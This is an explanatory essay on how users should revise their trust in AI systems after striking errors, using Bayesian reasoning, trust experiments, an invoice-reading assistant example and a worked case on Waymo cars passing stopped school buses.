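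This explains why people in the coin experiment found 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing than 32 in 60. If a biased coin lands on its favored side 60 percent of the time, and before any tosses was equally likely to favor heads or tails, 4 heads in 5 make it 77 percent likely that the coin favors heads, while 32 in 60 make it 84 percent likely. Only the lead of heads over tails matters, and it is three after the 5 tosses and four after the 60. Kahneman and Tversky concluded in 1972 that people generally disregard sample size, though other experimenters found that people take it into account in many tasks.

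In a similar case with AI, a user thinks she is equally likely to have a good AI that gets 10 percent of answers wrong or a weak one that gets 30 percent wrong. If she sees 2 errors in 4 answers, the chance that she has the weak one rises to 84 percent. If she sees 15 errors in 60, it rises to more than 99 percent. A person who attends mainly to strength will be more alarmed by the 2 errors in 4, because half the answers were wrong instead of a quarter.

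Tversky uses the same idea to explain why some experimenters found that people change their beliefs too little and others found that they change them too much. Experimenters who found too little change typically showed people large samples of moderate evidence, while those who found too much asked about fairly strong effects in small samples. This could also explain why people change their beliefs about an AI too little over many rounds but lose confidence suddenly after one absurd answer. None of the AI experiments compared the two situations directly, so they don't establish this explanation.

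### When it helps to recall the worst cases

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that recalling extreme events too often can be an efficient use of limited thought when the stakes are high. For example, the bookkeeper's assistant misreads 1 percent of totals, and each missed error costs $300. Using a reading unchecked costs $3 on average and saves only $2, so she should check every reading. But she doesn't know the error rate, and she has time to recall only five past readings before she decides.

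If readings come to mind in proportion to how often they occurred, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the five she recalls is an error. She will then conclude that errors cost nothing and make the wrong choice. Suppose instead that each reading that comes to mind has a 50 percent chance of being an error, and that she corrects for this by counting each error as a fiftieth of one. Each error she recalls then adds $1.20 to her estimate of the average cost. She makes the right choice whenever she recalls at least two errors, which happens 81 percent of the time.

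The advantage depends on errors being expensive. If each one cost only $20, she should use the readings unchecked, and ordinary recall would lead her to do so 95 percent of the time. The advantage also depends on the correction. If she forgot it and took her memories at face value, she would think half of all readings were wrong. This argument can therefore justify what she recalls, and perhaps what she decides, but it doesn't make an inflated estimate of the error rate correct.

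### Users who have never seen a failure

Research on decisions from experience suggests that people may worry too little about rare errors. Tversky (1992) notes in *Decision Under Conflict* that people tend to avoid a small chance of a loss when experimenters state the odds of a gamble. But Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learned the odds by trying the options themselves gave rare events too little weight.

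Small samples alone can produce this effect. If an AI gets 1 percent of answers wrong and 1,000 people each check 20 answers, about 818 of them will see no errors, and the other 182 will see an error rate of at least 5 percent. If everyone takes the rate they saw as the AI's true error rate, the first group will trust the AI too much and the second will trust it far too little. We will probably hear more from the second group, since people rarely post about an AI that made no errors.

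How people learn about an error may therefore matter. Someone who reads about the car wash question in the news sees a striking failure without the ordinary answers around it, and may overestimate how often chatbots fail. But a daily user who has never caught a chatbot in a mistake may underestimate its error rate, so a sharp fall in her trust after the first error could be mostly a correction.

### Holding the evidence constant

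To separate vividness from evidence, an experimenter could give everyone the same information about an error and vary only how striking or recent it is. For example, half the participants could see a $48,000 misreading in a plain list, while the other half see the same misreading with a picture of the invoice and a worried supplier. An ideal observer would draw the same conclusion from both presentations. Comparing a $48,000 misreading with a $430 one wouldn't be enough, because the two may point to different faults.

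Alternatively, the experimenter could vary the AI's stated record while keeping the error and its presentation the same. The table gives the predictions for these and related tests.

| What the experimenter varies | What an ideal observer concludes | What the suspected habit would produce |
|---|---|---|
| How strikingly the same error is presented | No difference | Availability: a higher estimated error rate after the striking version |
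| Whether the error comes early or late, in an order that participants know is random | No difference | Availability: a higher estimate after a late error |
| A record of 10 or of 500 errors in 10,000 | An error rate of 0.12% or 5.0% | Base-rate neglect: similar estimates |
| 2 errors in 4 answers, or 15 in 60 | An 84% or a 99% chance that the AI is weak | Strength over weight: more alarm at 2 in 4 |
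| How much an error would cost | No difference in the error rate | Extra recall of costly events: a higher estimate when errors cost more, unless people correct for it |

Participants would have to estimate error rates instead of rating their trust, and say which errors they remember. If availability is the cause, the people who remember the striking error best should give the highest estimates, and the difference in estimates should shrink when a running count of errors stays on the screen.

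When the system may have changed, the time between two errors gives another test. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which people thought a repeated item had appeared more often if its repetitions were further apart. If the same is true of AI errors, two misreadings 100 invoices apart should seem more frequent than two close together. The change-point observer, however, should treat the close pair as stronger evidence that the assistant has got worse. In the earlier example, it puts the probability of that at 65 percent when the second misreading follows nine correct readings, but at only about 17 percent when it follows 100.

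### One error among 14 images

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to running the first two tests in the table. Their 364 participants acted as military operators looking for threats or as moderators protecting teenagers from harmful images on social media. Each saw 14 images with an AI's classification, said whether they agreed with it, and then learned the correct answer.

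Some groups saw the AI make no errors. The others saw it make exactly one, flagging something harmless as dangerous on the first image, the last or a random one. An earlier group of 117 people had rated the possible errors as severe or not severe. The table shows participants' average trust afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Error on the first image | Error at a random point | Error on the last image | No error |
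|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

One minor error among 14 images hardly affected trust, though under the counting model with a uniform prior it should have doubled the expected error rate, from 6.3 to 12.5 percent. A severe error did lower trust, most of all when it came last. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the two groups in the last column saw no errors and their ratings still differ by 0.14. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the effects of severity and timing were each statistically significant, but the extra loss of trust from a severe error at the end was not (p = 0.08).

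Severe errors could lower trust scores without any effect of vividness, because three of the trust questionnaire's 12 statements were about danger, such as whether it was risky to interact with the AI. A person who thinks that severe errors do more harm should answer those three differently even if her estimate of the error rate hasn't changed. If the score is the average of all 12, a one-point change on each of the three would lower it by 0.25. Among participants who saw an error, the average difference in score between the severe and minor groups was about 0.35.

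Freel and colleagues think that late errors probably did more damage because of recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. But participants had no reason to think that the AI's accuracy was constant, and those who saw an error on the first image then saw 13 correct answers. In the change-point example, a misreading leaves a 17 percent chance that the assistant has got worse, and 13 later correct readings reduce this to about 6 percent. A late error should therefore cause more concern than an early one, at least when the system may have changed. This explanation doesn't fit the minor errors very well, since trust was no lower when they came last.

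Some of the participants' comments also sound more like reasoning about evidence than like the effect of a vivid memory. One person who saw an error on the first image decided that the AI was surprisingly good after it got the rest right. Another thought that the 13 correct answers meant nothing, because the AI had shown that it could make substantial mistakes. (People don't always know why they trust something less, so these comments can't rule out an effect of memory.)

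The researchers found significant differences between individual groups only in the military setting, and concluded that people there are less forgiving of late, severe errors. However, the test of whether the setting changed the combined effect of severity and timing was far from significant (p = 0.58), so the evidence for this conclusion is weak. Earlier studies of robots also conflict on timing. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

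### What people remember

Other AI experiments come close to parts of the test. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment disregarded the AI's success rate, which resembles base-rate neglect, but the experiment varied only whether people learned that rate, not the rate itself. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people saw a summary of errors before bidding. The summary may have reduced any effect of vividness, if vivid errors distort impressions mainly when people rely on memory. Repeating the experiment without the summary would test this.

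The parenting-chatbot experiment varied how strange the answers were while keeping them equally useful, but a strange answer may also be evidence of a fault. Papenmeier and colleagues avoided that problem by asking people only about answers they had already seen, though participants may simply have noticed more of the easy errors.

None of these results links distrust of an AI to what people remember about it, so they can't establish that availability causes the distrust. An experimenter could look for that link by adapting the famous-names study. Participants would see 30 readings from each of two assistants, with every error clearly marked. One assistant would make four absurd errors and the other five dull ones. Some participants would say which assistant had made more errors, with a reward for the right answer, and others would list all the errors they could remember.

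If most people picked the assistant with the absurd errors, and those errors were also the ones people remembered, availability would be the likely explanation. The experimenter could then tell another group the correct counts and ask which assistant would make more errors on the next 30 invoices. Those who still chose the assistant with the absurd errors would be treating absurdity as evidence of a fault, not miscounting. Checking the next 30 invoices could show whether they were right.

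## How to respond to a vivid error in proportion

The bookkeeper can respond sensibly to the $48,000 misreading without knowing how much of her alarm comes from its vividness. She needs to find out what went wrong, revise her estimate of the error rate, and weigh it against what another error would cost.

### Find out whose error it was

She should first check the invoice, since the total might really be 48,000 in another currency. If the total is $480, she should look at what the assistant returned before any other program handled it. An accounting program that drops decimal points would turn a correct 480.00 into 48000, and replacing the assistant wouldn't help.

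People often misjudge which system caused a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Players saw the results only after a series of decisions. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. They also tended to blame one of the advisers. The sample is small, and the researchers inferred much of this from how people played the next game.

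### Write down the earlier estimate

Before she tests anything, she should write down the error rate she expected before the misreading and the number of checked readings behind it. In the counting model with a uniform prior, those are 0.50 percent and 200. If she waits until she has the results, she may misremember how confident she was. The count should include only readings she compared with the original invoice.

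### Repeat the task, then vary it

Repeating the misread invoice and then trying variants of it shows how far the fault extends.

| What she gives the assistant | If it makes errors | If it makes none |
|---|---|---|
| The same file, ten times | Something about this invoice causes the error, at least sometimes | The error was probably an occasional slip |
| Ten other invoices from the same supplier | The fault affects that supplier's invoices | The fault is probably narrower |
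| Ten invoices from other suppliers that share a suspected feature, such as a decimal comma | The feature is probably the cause | She should look for another cause |
| Thirty recent invoices of the ordinary kind | The fault is general, and may be new | A large recent decline is unlikely |

Small tests reliably find only frequent errors. An error that occurs one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten trials, and a 96 percent chance in thirty. If the assistant misreads one ordinary total in 100, the chance of seeing that error in a test of thirty invoices is only about 26 percent.

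She can also rerun the 200 old invoices, since she already knows the correct totals. If the assistant now misreads several of them, it has probably changed. If it reads them all correctly again, she shouldn't count them as 200 new checks, because they show little about invoices it hasn't seen. She also shouldn't count errors on invoices she altered to provoke a mistake.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of failures is worth teaching to users:

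coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern

Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for the error ratio (wrong answers to right ones), or one wrong answer in three, but suggest a lower cutoff when errors are serious. If the assistant misreads nine of ten invoices with decimal commas, the ratio is 9, so the bookkeeper clearly needs a rule for those invoices. Coverage, the share of all errors that fit the pattern, shows how much such a rule would achieve. On a set of school math problems, the one pattern that met the cutoff for GPT-4o accounted for only 11 percent of the model's errors, so a user who avoided those problems would still have faced the rest.

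### Lower confidence where the fault is

When auditors find an error in a sample, the UK audit regulator's standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (FRC, 2025), requires them to investigate its nature and cause. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, auditors may extend the tests to every item with that feature. They can apply a sample's results only to the group of items it was drawn from.

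The bookkeeper can follow the same rules. Suppose none of her first 200 invoices had a decimal comma, but the misread invoice did, and the assistant then misreads nine of ten other invoices with commas. Starting from a uniform prior, those ten tests give an expected error rate of 10/12, or about 83 percent, for invoices with commas. She can then leave the $48,000 error out of the count for invoices without commas, which brings their expected error rate back to 0.50 percent.

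An auditor needs good evidence before she excludes an error as an anomaly. The British standard allows this only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has made her highly certain that the error isn't representative of the other items. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, has the same rule. It guards against convenient excuses, because any misread invoice will have some feature that the others lack, which an auditor could use to call it an anomaly.

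If she finds no cause, she keeps the misreading in the general count, and the expected error rate is 0.99 percent. If the assistant misreads three of the thirty ordinary invoices, her old record probably no longer describes it. The thirty new readings alone give an expected error rate of 4/32, or 12.5 percent. She should extend her doubts to other jobs, such as reading purchase orders, only if the assistant also fails on variants from those jobs.

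### Choose unchecked use, checked use or a stop

If each missed error costs $300, the error rate must be below 0.67 percent for unchecked use to be better than typing. If a check costs 50 cents, checking each reading is best when the error rate is between about 0.19 and 5 percent. The table applies these thresholds to the possible test results.

| What the tests show | Expected error rate | If a check costs 50 cents | If checking takes as long as typing |
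|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices with commas fail | 83% for those invoices | Type them in | Type them in |
| The same | 0.50% for the others | Check each reading | Use unchecked |
| No cause found | 0.99% | Check each reading | Type in the totals |
| Three of 30 ordinary invoices fail | 12.5% | Type in the totals | Type in the totals |

These thresholds assume that she never makes a typing mistake. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. About 0.29 percent of entries were wrong when one person typed in the data, compared with 0.14 percent when two people typed the same data independently and a third resolved the differences.

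If the bookkeeper also mistypes 0.29 percent of totals, and each mistake costs $300, her typing errors cost about 87 cents per invoice. The threshold for unchecked use then rises from 0.67 to about 0.96 percent. The counting model's 0.99 percent is still just above that threshold, but the mixture model's 0.86 percent is now below it, so under the mixture model she should no longer prefer typing to unchecked use. Typists in clinical research may be more or less accurate than she is, so she would do better to measure her own error rate.

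She can also check only some readings. Auditors often give more attention to the largest items, because a small share of items can make up most of the money. A rule to check every reading above $5,000 would have caught the $48,000 error with little work, but it would miss a $48,000 invoice that the assistant reads as $480.

### Set in advance what would restore use

She should decide now how many correct readings would persuade her to stop typing or checking, so that she doesn't keep raising the number because she still feels uneasy. She can collect these readings while she is still typing or checking the totals. The table gives three possible tests for the 0.67 percent threshold and the chance that assistants with different error rates would pass each one.

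| Basis of the test | Further correct readings needed, with no errors | Passes if it misreads 1 in 100 | Passes if it misreads 1 in 200 | Passes if it misreads 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting model, expected error rate | 98 | 37% | 61% | 99% |
| Mixture model, expected error rate | 110 | 33% | 58% | 99% |
| No prior, 95% confidence | About 450 | 1% | 10% | 96% |

The first two tests require only that the expected error rate fall below 0.67 percent, and both count the 200 earlier successes in the AI's favor. In the counting model, the expected rate is 2 ÷ (203 + further correct readings), which falls below the threshold after 98 further correct readings. In the mixture model, the probability of a flaw has to fall from 85 to about 66 percent, which takes 110 further correct readings. The two numbers are close only because of the error rates assumed for the sound and flawed types.

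The third test ignores the earlier record and requires much more certainty. It comes from a rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. For the bookkeeper, being that confident that the probability of an error is at most 0.67 percent would take about 450 cases without one (3 ÷ 0.67 percent).

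Most of the difference comes from how confident she wants to be. To be 95 percent sure under the counting model, she would need about 508 more correct readings, even with credit for the first 200. That is more than the 450 needed in a test that starts again from zero, because the model also counts the misreading, which the test leaves out.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) use a far stricter method for safety-critical software. In Littlewood and Wright's nuclear example, a uniform prior required 9,229 demands in total after one failure. Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, then assume the worst within each range. The total rises to between about 52,000 and 63,000, depending on where they draw the boundaries between ranges. With some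 boundaries, no number of successes is enough after a single failure. This strictness may suit a reactor, but it would be excessive for an assistant whose errors cost $300.

If the firm can easily absorb an occasional $300 loss, she should use the expected error rate. The 450-reading test would reject nine out of ten assistants that misread one total in 200, although they are good enough for her to use unchecked. The test makes more sense if she has to assure someone else that the error rate is below the limit.

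Several things can change these numbers:

- **Cheap checks.** If a check costs 50 cents, she should keep checking until the error rate is below about 0.19 percent. That takes 878 further correct readings in the counting model, about 333 in the mixture model and about 1,620 for 95 percent confidence without a prior.
- **A larger loss.** If a missed error costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent. The documentation for reliability, a software package for engineers, gives 2,995 tests without a failure as the requirement for 95 percent confidence at that level.
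- **Another error.** A second misreading during the test raises the requirement from 98 to 247 correct readings in the counting model, and from 110 to about 570 in the mixture model. In the test without a prior, any error means that she hasn't shown what she set out to show.
- **Errors she overlooks.** Garza and colleagues cite research from other fields in which human inspection had error rates of 16 to 30 percent. If she overlooks 30 percent of misreadings, she needs about 640 apparently correct readings instead of 450.

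### Signs of over-reaction

A user is probably overreacting if she would do the same thing regardless of the test results. If the bookkeeper still types in every total herself after learning that only invoices with commas fail, she has treated a local fault as a general one. She can guard against this by asking herself, before she runs the tests, which results, if any, would lead her to keep using the assistant.

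Another sign is that she gives up the assistant without asking how many errors she or a clerk would make instead. This can make her work much less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI whose advice was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. Even if every override of wrong advice produced the right answer, they were right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had always followed the AI. These figures show how much accuracy people lost by relying too little on the AI, but they don't show that an earlier error caused the overrides.

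A very low trust rating is also a warning that a person may be rejecting correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people rejected correct AI advice most often when their trust was below 5 on its scale, and accepted wrong advice most often when it was 9 or 10. Across levels of trust, the correlation between trust and wrongly rejecting advice ranged from −0.90 to −0.74. These correlations are between group averages, so they are weaker evidence about any one person.

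### Signs of under-reaction

A user who explains away each new error is making the opposite mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper blames one misreading on a comma, another on a faint scan and a third on an unusual font, without testing any of these explanations. After three errors and 200 correct readings, she should still expect an error rate of about 2 percent, however plausible her explanations are. She should leave an error out of the general count only when she has confirmed its cause and handles such invoices differently.

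She would also under-react if she counted unchecked readings as successes. If she had used 1,000 more readings without checking them and assumed they were all correct, her expected error rate after the misreading would be 0.17 percent instead of 0.99 percent. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the readings were correct, because a supplier she has overpaid may not mention it.

People can also fail to react when a system gets worse in front of them. In tests of *CRiDiT* (2026), software that tracks a user's trust alongside an AI's performance, participants left their trust unchanged on 16 of the 25 occasions when performance declined. A fixed warning alone had almost no effect. An experimenter chose when to show other prompts, so the study doesn't show how well those worked.

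### Aids that researchers have tried

Continued feedback on whether the AI was right has the best support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. The AI was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful AIs 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed helpful AIs 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent.

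Even feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of an answer. In the first experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of one group of fewer than 40 students on the fifth question. The researchers had chosen that question because the students had little confidence in their own answers. The AI had been told to be as persuasive as possible, so people may find it easier to resist ordinary mistakes.

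Feedback may also improve how well people and AI perform together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies that compared such teams with the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams did 0.34 standard deviations better in studies that gave feedback than in those that didn't, though the 95 percent interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, the difference was 0.60. In studies with explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone. Only 10 of the studies gave feedback and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

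In a small trial, practice with an AI's typical errors helped people predict where it would fail. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, then asked again. Eighteen predicted better the second time, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

Some of that gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice, since the study had no untaught group for comparison. People also improved, from 0 to 63 percent, on questions that matched none of the patterns they had learned. On four subjects they got worse, apparently because they applied patterns where they didn't belong. Their accuracy on questions about machine learning fell from 50 to 8 percent. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, with the same kind of lesson, found no improvement in people's own answers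 when they used a language model. If the bookkeeper teaches colleagues about the comma, she should also show them invoices the rule doesn't cover, so that they don't misapply it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI's stated accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. But in Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs, the AI's success rate hardly affected how people revised their estimates. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that a specific and credible error rate could itself teach people to judge an assistant's answers, but this is untested. It also warns that beginners may learn little from an assistant's errors unless someone explains them.

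The right aid depends partly on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that on visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, while adding an explanation raised only their confidence. On law school admission questions, explanations from a language model helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found that presenting an AI neutrally made people less likely to hand it every problem.

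The right response also depends on where the user goes wrong. *The Belief Update Gate* distinguishes people whose stated beliefs don't change after feedback, those whose beliefs change too little, and those whose beliefs change while their use of the AI stays the same. For the first group, it suggests testing running summaries of the AI's performance. A bookkeeper who correctly puts the error rate at 0.99 percent but still pays invoices unchecked needs something else, such as a written rule that sets the error rate at which she must start checking.

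## A worked case: driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a much longer public record than the bookkeeper's assistant. Its cars have driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, a mistake any trained driver would recognize. During the same period, the company reported that its cars had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. How much confidence in the cars should a parent in Austin, Texas, have lost?

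### What the cars did

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

More reports soon followed. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives the count by then as at least two dozen. Atlanta's schools told Blad about nine more incidents. Waymo says none of the Austin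 incidents involved a collision.

### One fault in 3,067 cars

Waymo explained the problem in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The car had responded to the bus and then applied the wrong rule, though to a bystander it seemed unable to recognize a school bus.

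All 3,067 driverless cars had the faulty software, so a violation in Austin was evidence about the cars in Atlanta. The millions of miles Waymo had driven before August were only weak evidence against this fault, because the feature hadn't caused this behavior until the new release. Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. It found the cause in October and updated every car between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

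This fault may not explain every violation. The filing links only 12 citations to it, and Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

### Whether the repair worked

Violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives preliminary findings on one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

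This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stayed where it was until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, so the November repair may have worked as Waymo designed it. But a parent at the bus stop needs to know whether the whole service, including its remote workers, stops for buses, and in this case it failed to.

The Austin counts allow a rough test of the repair. At least four of the roughly 24 violations came after the update. If it was exactly four, the rate fell from about 1.5 a week (20 in the first 13 weeks of the school year) to 0.6 a week (four in roughly seven school weeks). If the update had changed nothing, the chance of four or fewer violations after it would be about 4 percent. If the actual number was five, the corresponding chance would be 10 percent, so in January there was only moderate evidence that the update had helped.

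In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It says a majority of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, but its public summary gives no total. A majority doesn't by itself show that the repair failed, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. For example, if there were 25 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the update and 26 in about 36 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60 percent.

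Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging about how the cars behave now, but less so about the November update. If those 26 incidents all came before the end of March, they fell within about 14 school weeks, and the cars were still passing buses about as often as before the update. Something later would then have caused the improvement. The 26 incidents and the lack of recent citations are easier to reconcile if many of the incidents never led to a citation, which is possible because NHTSA asked Waymo for every allegation it knew of.

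No citations in about 20 school weeks is still substantial evidence. By the surgeons' rule of three, the rate is below about 0.15 a week with 95 percent confidence, a tenth of the Austin rate before the update. The comparison holds only if the cars met as many school buses as before and the cameras and police were just as likely to catch violations.

### Violations per stopped bus

To estimate an error rate, we need to know how many stopped buses the cars met. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each car, but the agency's summary of the new inquiry doesn't include it. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News only that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly".

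Suppose that means 3,000 a week. In the nine weeks from mid-September, when most cars got the faulty software, they would have met 27,000 stopped buses. Twelve citations works out to one for every 2,250 buses, but the violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

Suppose someone had expected one violation in 100,000 encounters, as firmly as if she had watched 100,000 of them. In the counting model, her estimate should rise to 13 in 127,000, or about one in 9,800, which is about ten times what she expected. Someone who held the same expectation less firmly should raise her estimate more.

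Peña also told CBS News that he was confident the cars did better around school buses than human drivers, and said that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo's total is far lower, but people also drive far more. Waymo had covered about 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, so its 24 violations come to at least 1.1 per million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), or about 9,500 miles each. If Austin's million or so residents drive the average distance, 10,000 violations a year come to about 1.05 per million miles. On this crude comparison, Waymo and human drivers had about the same violation rate. A proper comparison would count violations per stopped bus for both.

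### The overall crash rate

Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver in five cities through June 2026. Counting all crashes regardless of fault, it claims 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. It also claims 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95 percent. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58.

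Chance can't explain differences this large, but a badly chosen benchmark could. Several other comparisons point the same way, though not all are independent of the company:

- Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, found 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries over 7.1 million miles, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts. The reduction has hardly changed as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.
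- A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against recent cars with modern driver aids, the reduction was 90 percent.
- The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that in Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one.

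The Austin exception matters because most of the known school-bus violations happened there. The city accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's miles, so a poor record there would barely show in the company's average. The Institute's data end in 2024, before most of Waymo's driving in Austin, so they can't show how the cars compare there now.

### Two estimates that should move differently

The violations don't change the estimate of the past crash rate, because the 271 million miles already include the period when the cars were passing buses, and no crash resulted. They may still point to future crashes. Suppose, pessimistically, that the fleet commits 100 violations a year and that one in 100 seriously injures someone. At 200 million miles a year, roughly the pace of early 2026, the estimates change as follows.

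| | Before the school-bus reports | After them | Average human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal passes per stopped bus | 1 in 100,000 (assumed) | 1 in 9,800 | Unknown |
| Crashes with any injury, per year | 136 | 137 | 756 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, per year | 2.2 | 3.2 | 43 |

So a parent and a safety analyst can both be right if she now thinks the cars are ten times as likely to pass her child's stopped bus and he has barely changed his estimate of injury crashes. They would be wrong only if she concluded that the cars crash more than human drivers do, or if he cited the crash figures to her as evidence that the cars are safe around school buses.

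The last row is less favorable to Waymo. One extra serious crash a year is negligible among 137 crashes with injuries, but it would raise the number of serious crashes by almost half. When a system has very few severe failures, one new cause can account for a large share of them, even if the total is still far below that for human drivers.

Her doubts might also reasonably extend beyond buses. In May 2026 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In June it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either failing to recognize them or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In all three recalls, a car could keep going where a careful driver would have stopped. The software may have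 a common weakness in how it ranks competing priorities, but patterns are easy to find after the fact. A better test would be to predict where else the weakness should appear, such as at railroad crossings or accident scenes, and check how the cars behave there.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The RAND Corporation's figure of 275 million miles, mentioned earlier, comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The probability of no deaths in n miles at that rate is about e^(−rate × n), and it falls to 5 percent when

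n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

If nobody died, Waymo's 271 million miles are almost enough to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Waymo's figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so we can't tell from it how many of the three or so serious crashes were fatal. If all three were, the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as for human drivers.

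Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent takes far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that many deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years at 200 million miles a year. If they were safer, it would take even longer. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet because it includes rural highways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

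Waymo's software changes, as the August release shows, but all these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, a new version needed 19 million or 170 million new miles, depending on how confident the assessor was that it was no worse. Waymo's fleet would take five weeks or ten months to drive that far. Waymo began installing the November repair 11 weeks after the release that caused the fault, so a cautious assessor could still be waiting for enough miles on one version when the next arrived.

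### What mileage records leave out

Even a very long record can support the wrong conclusion if it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. The paper shows that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

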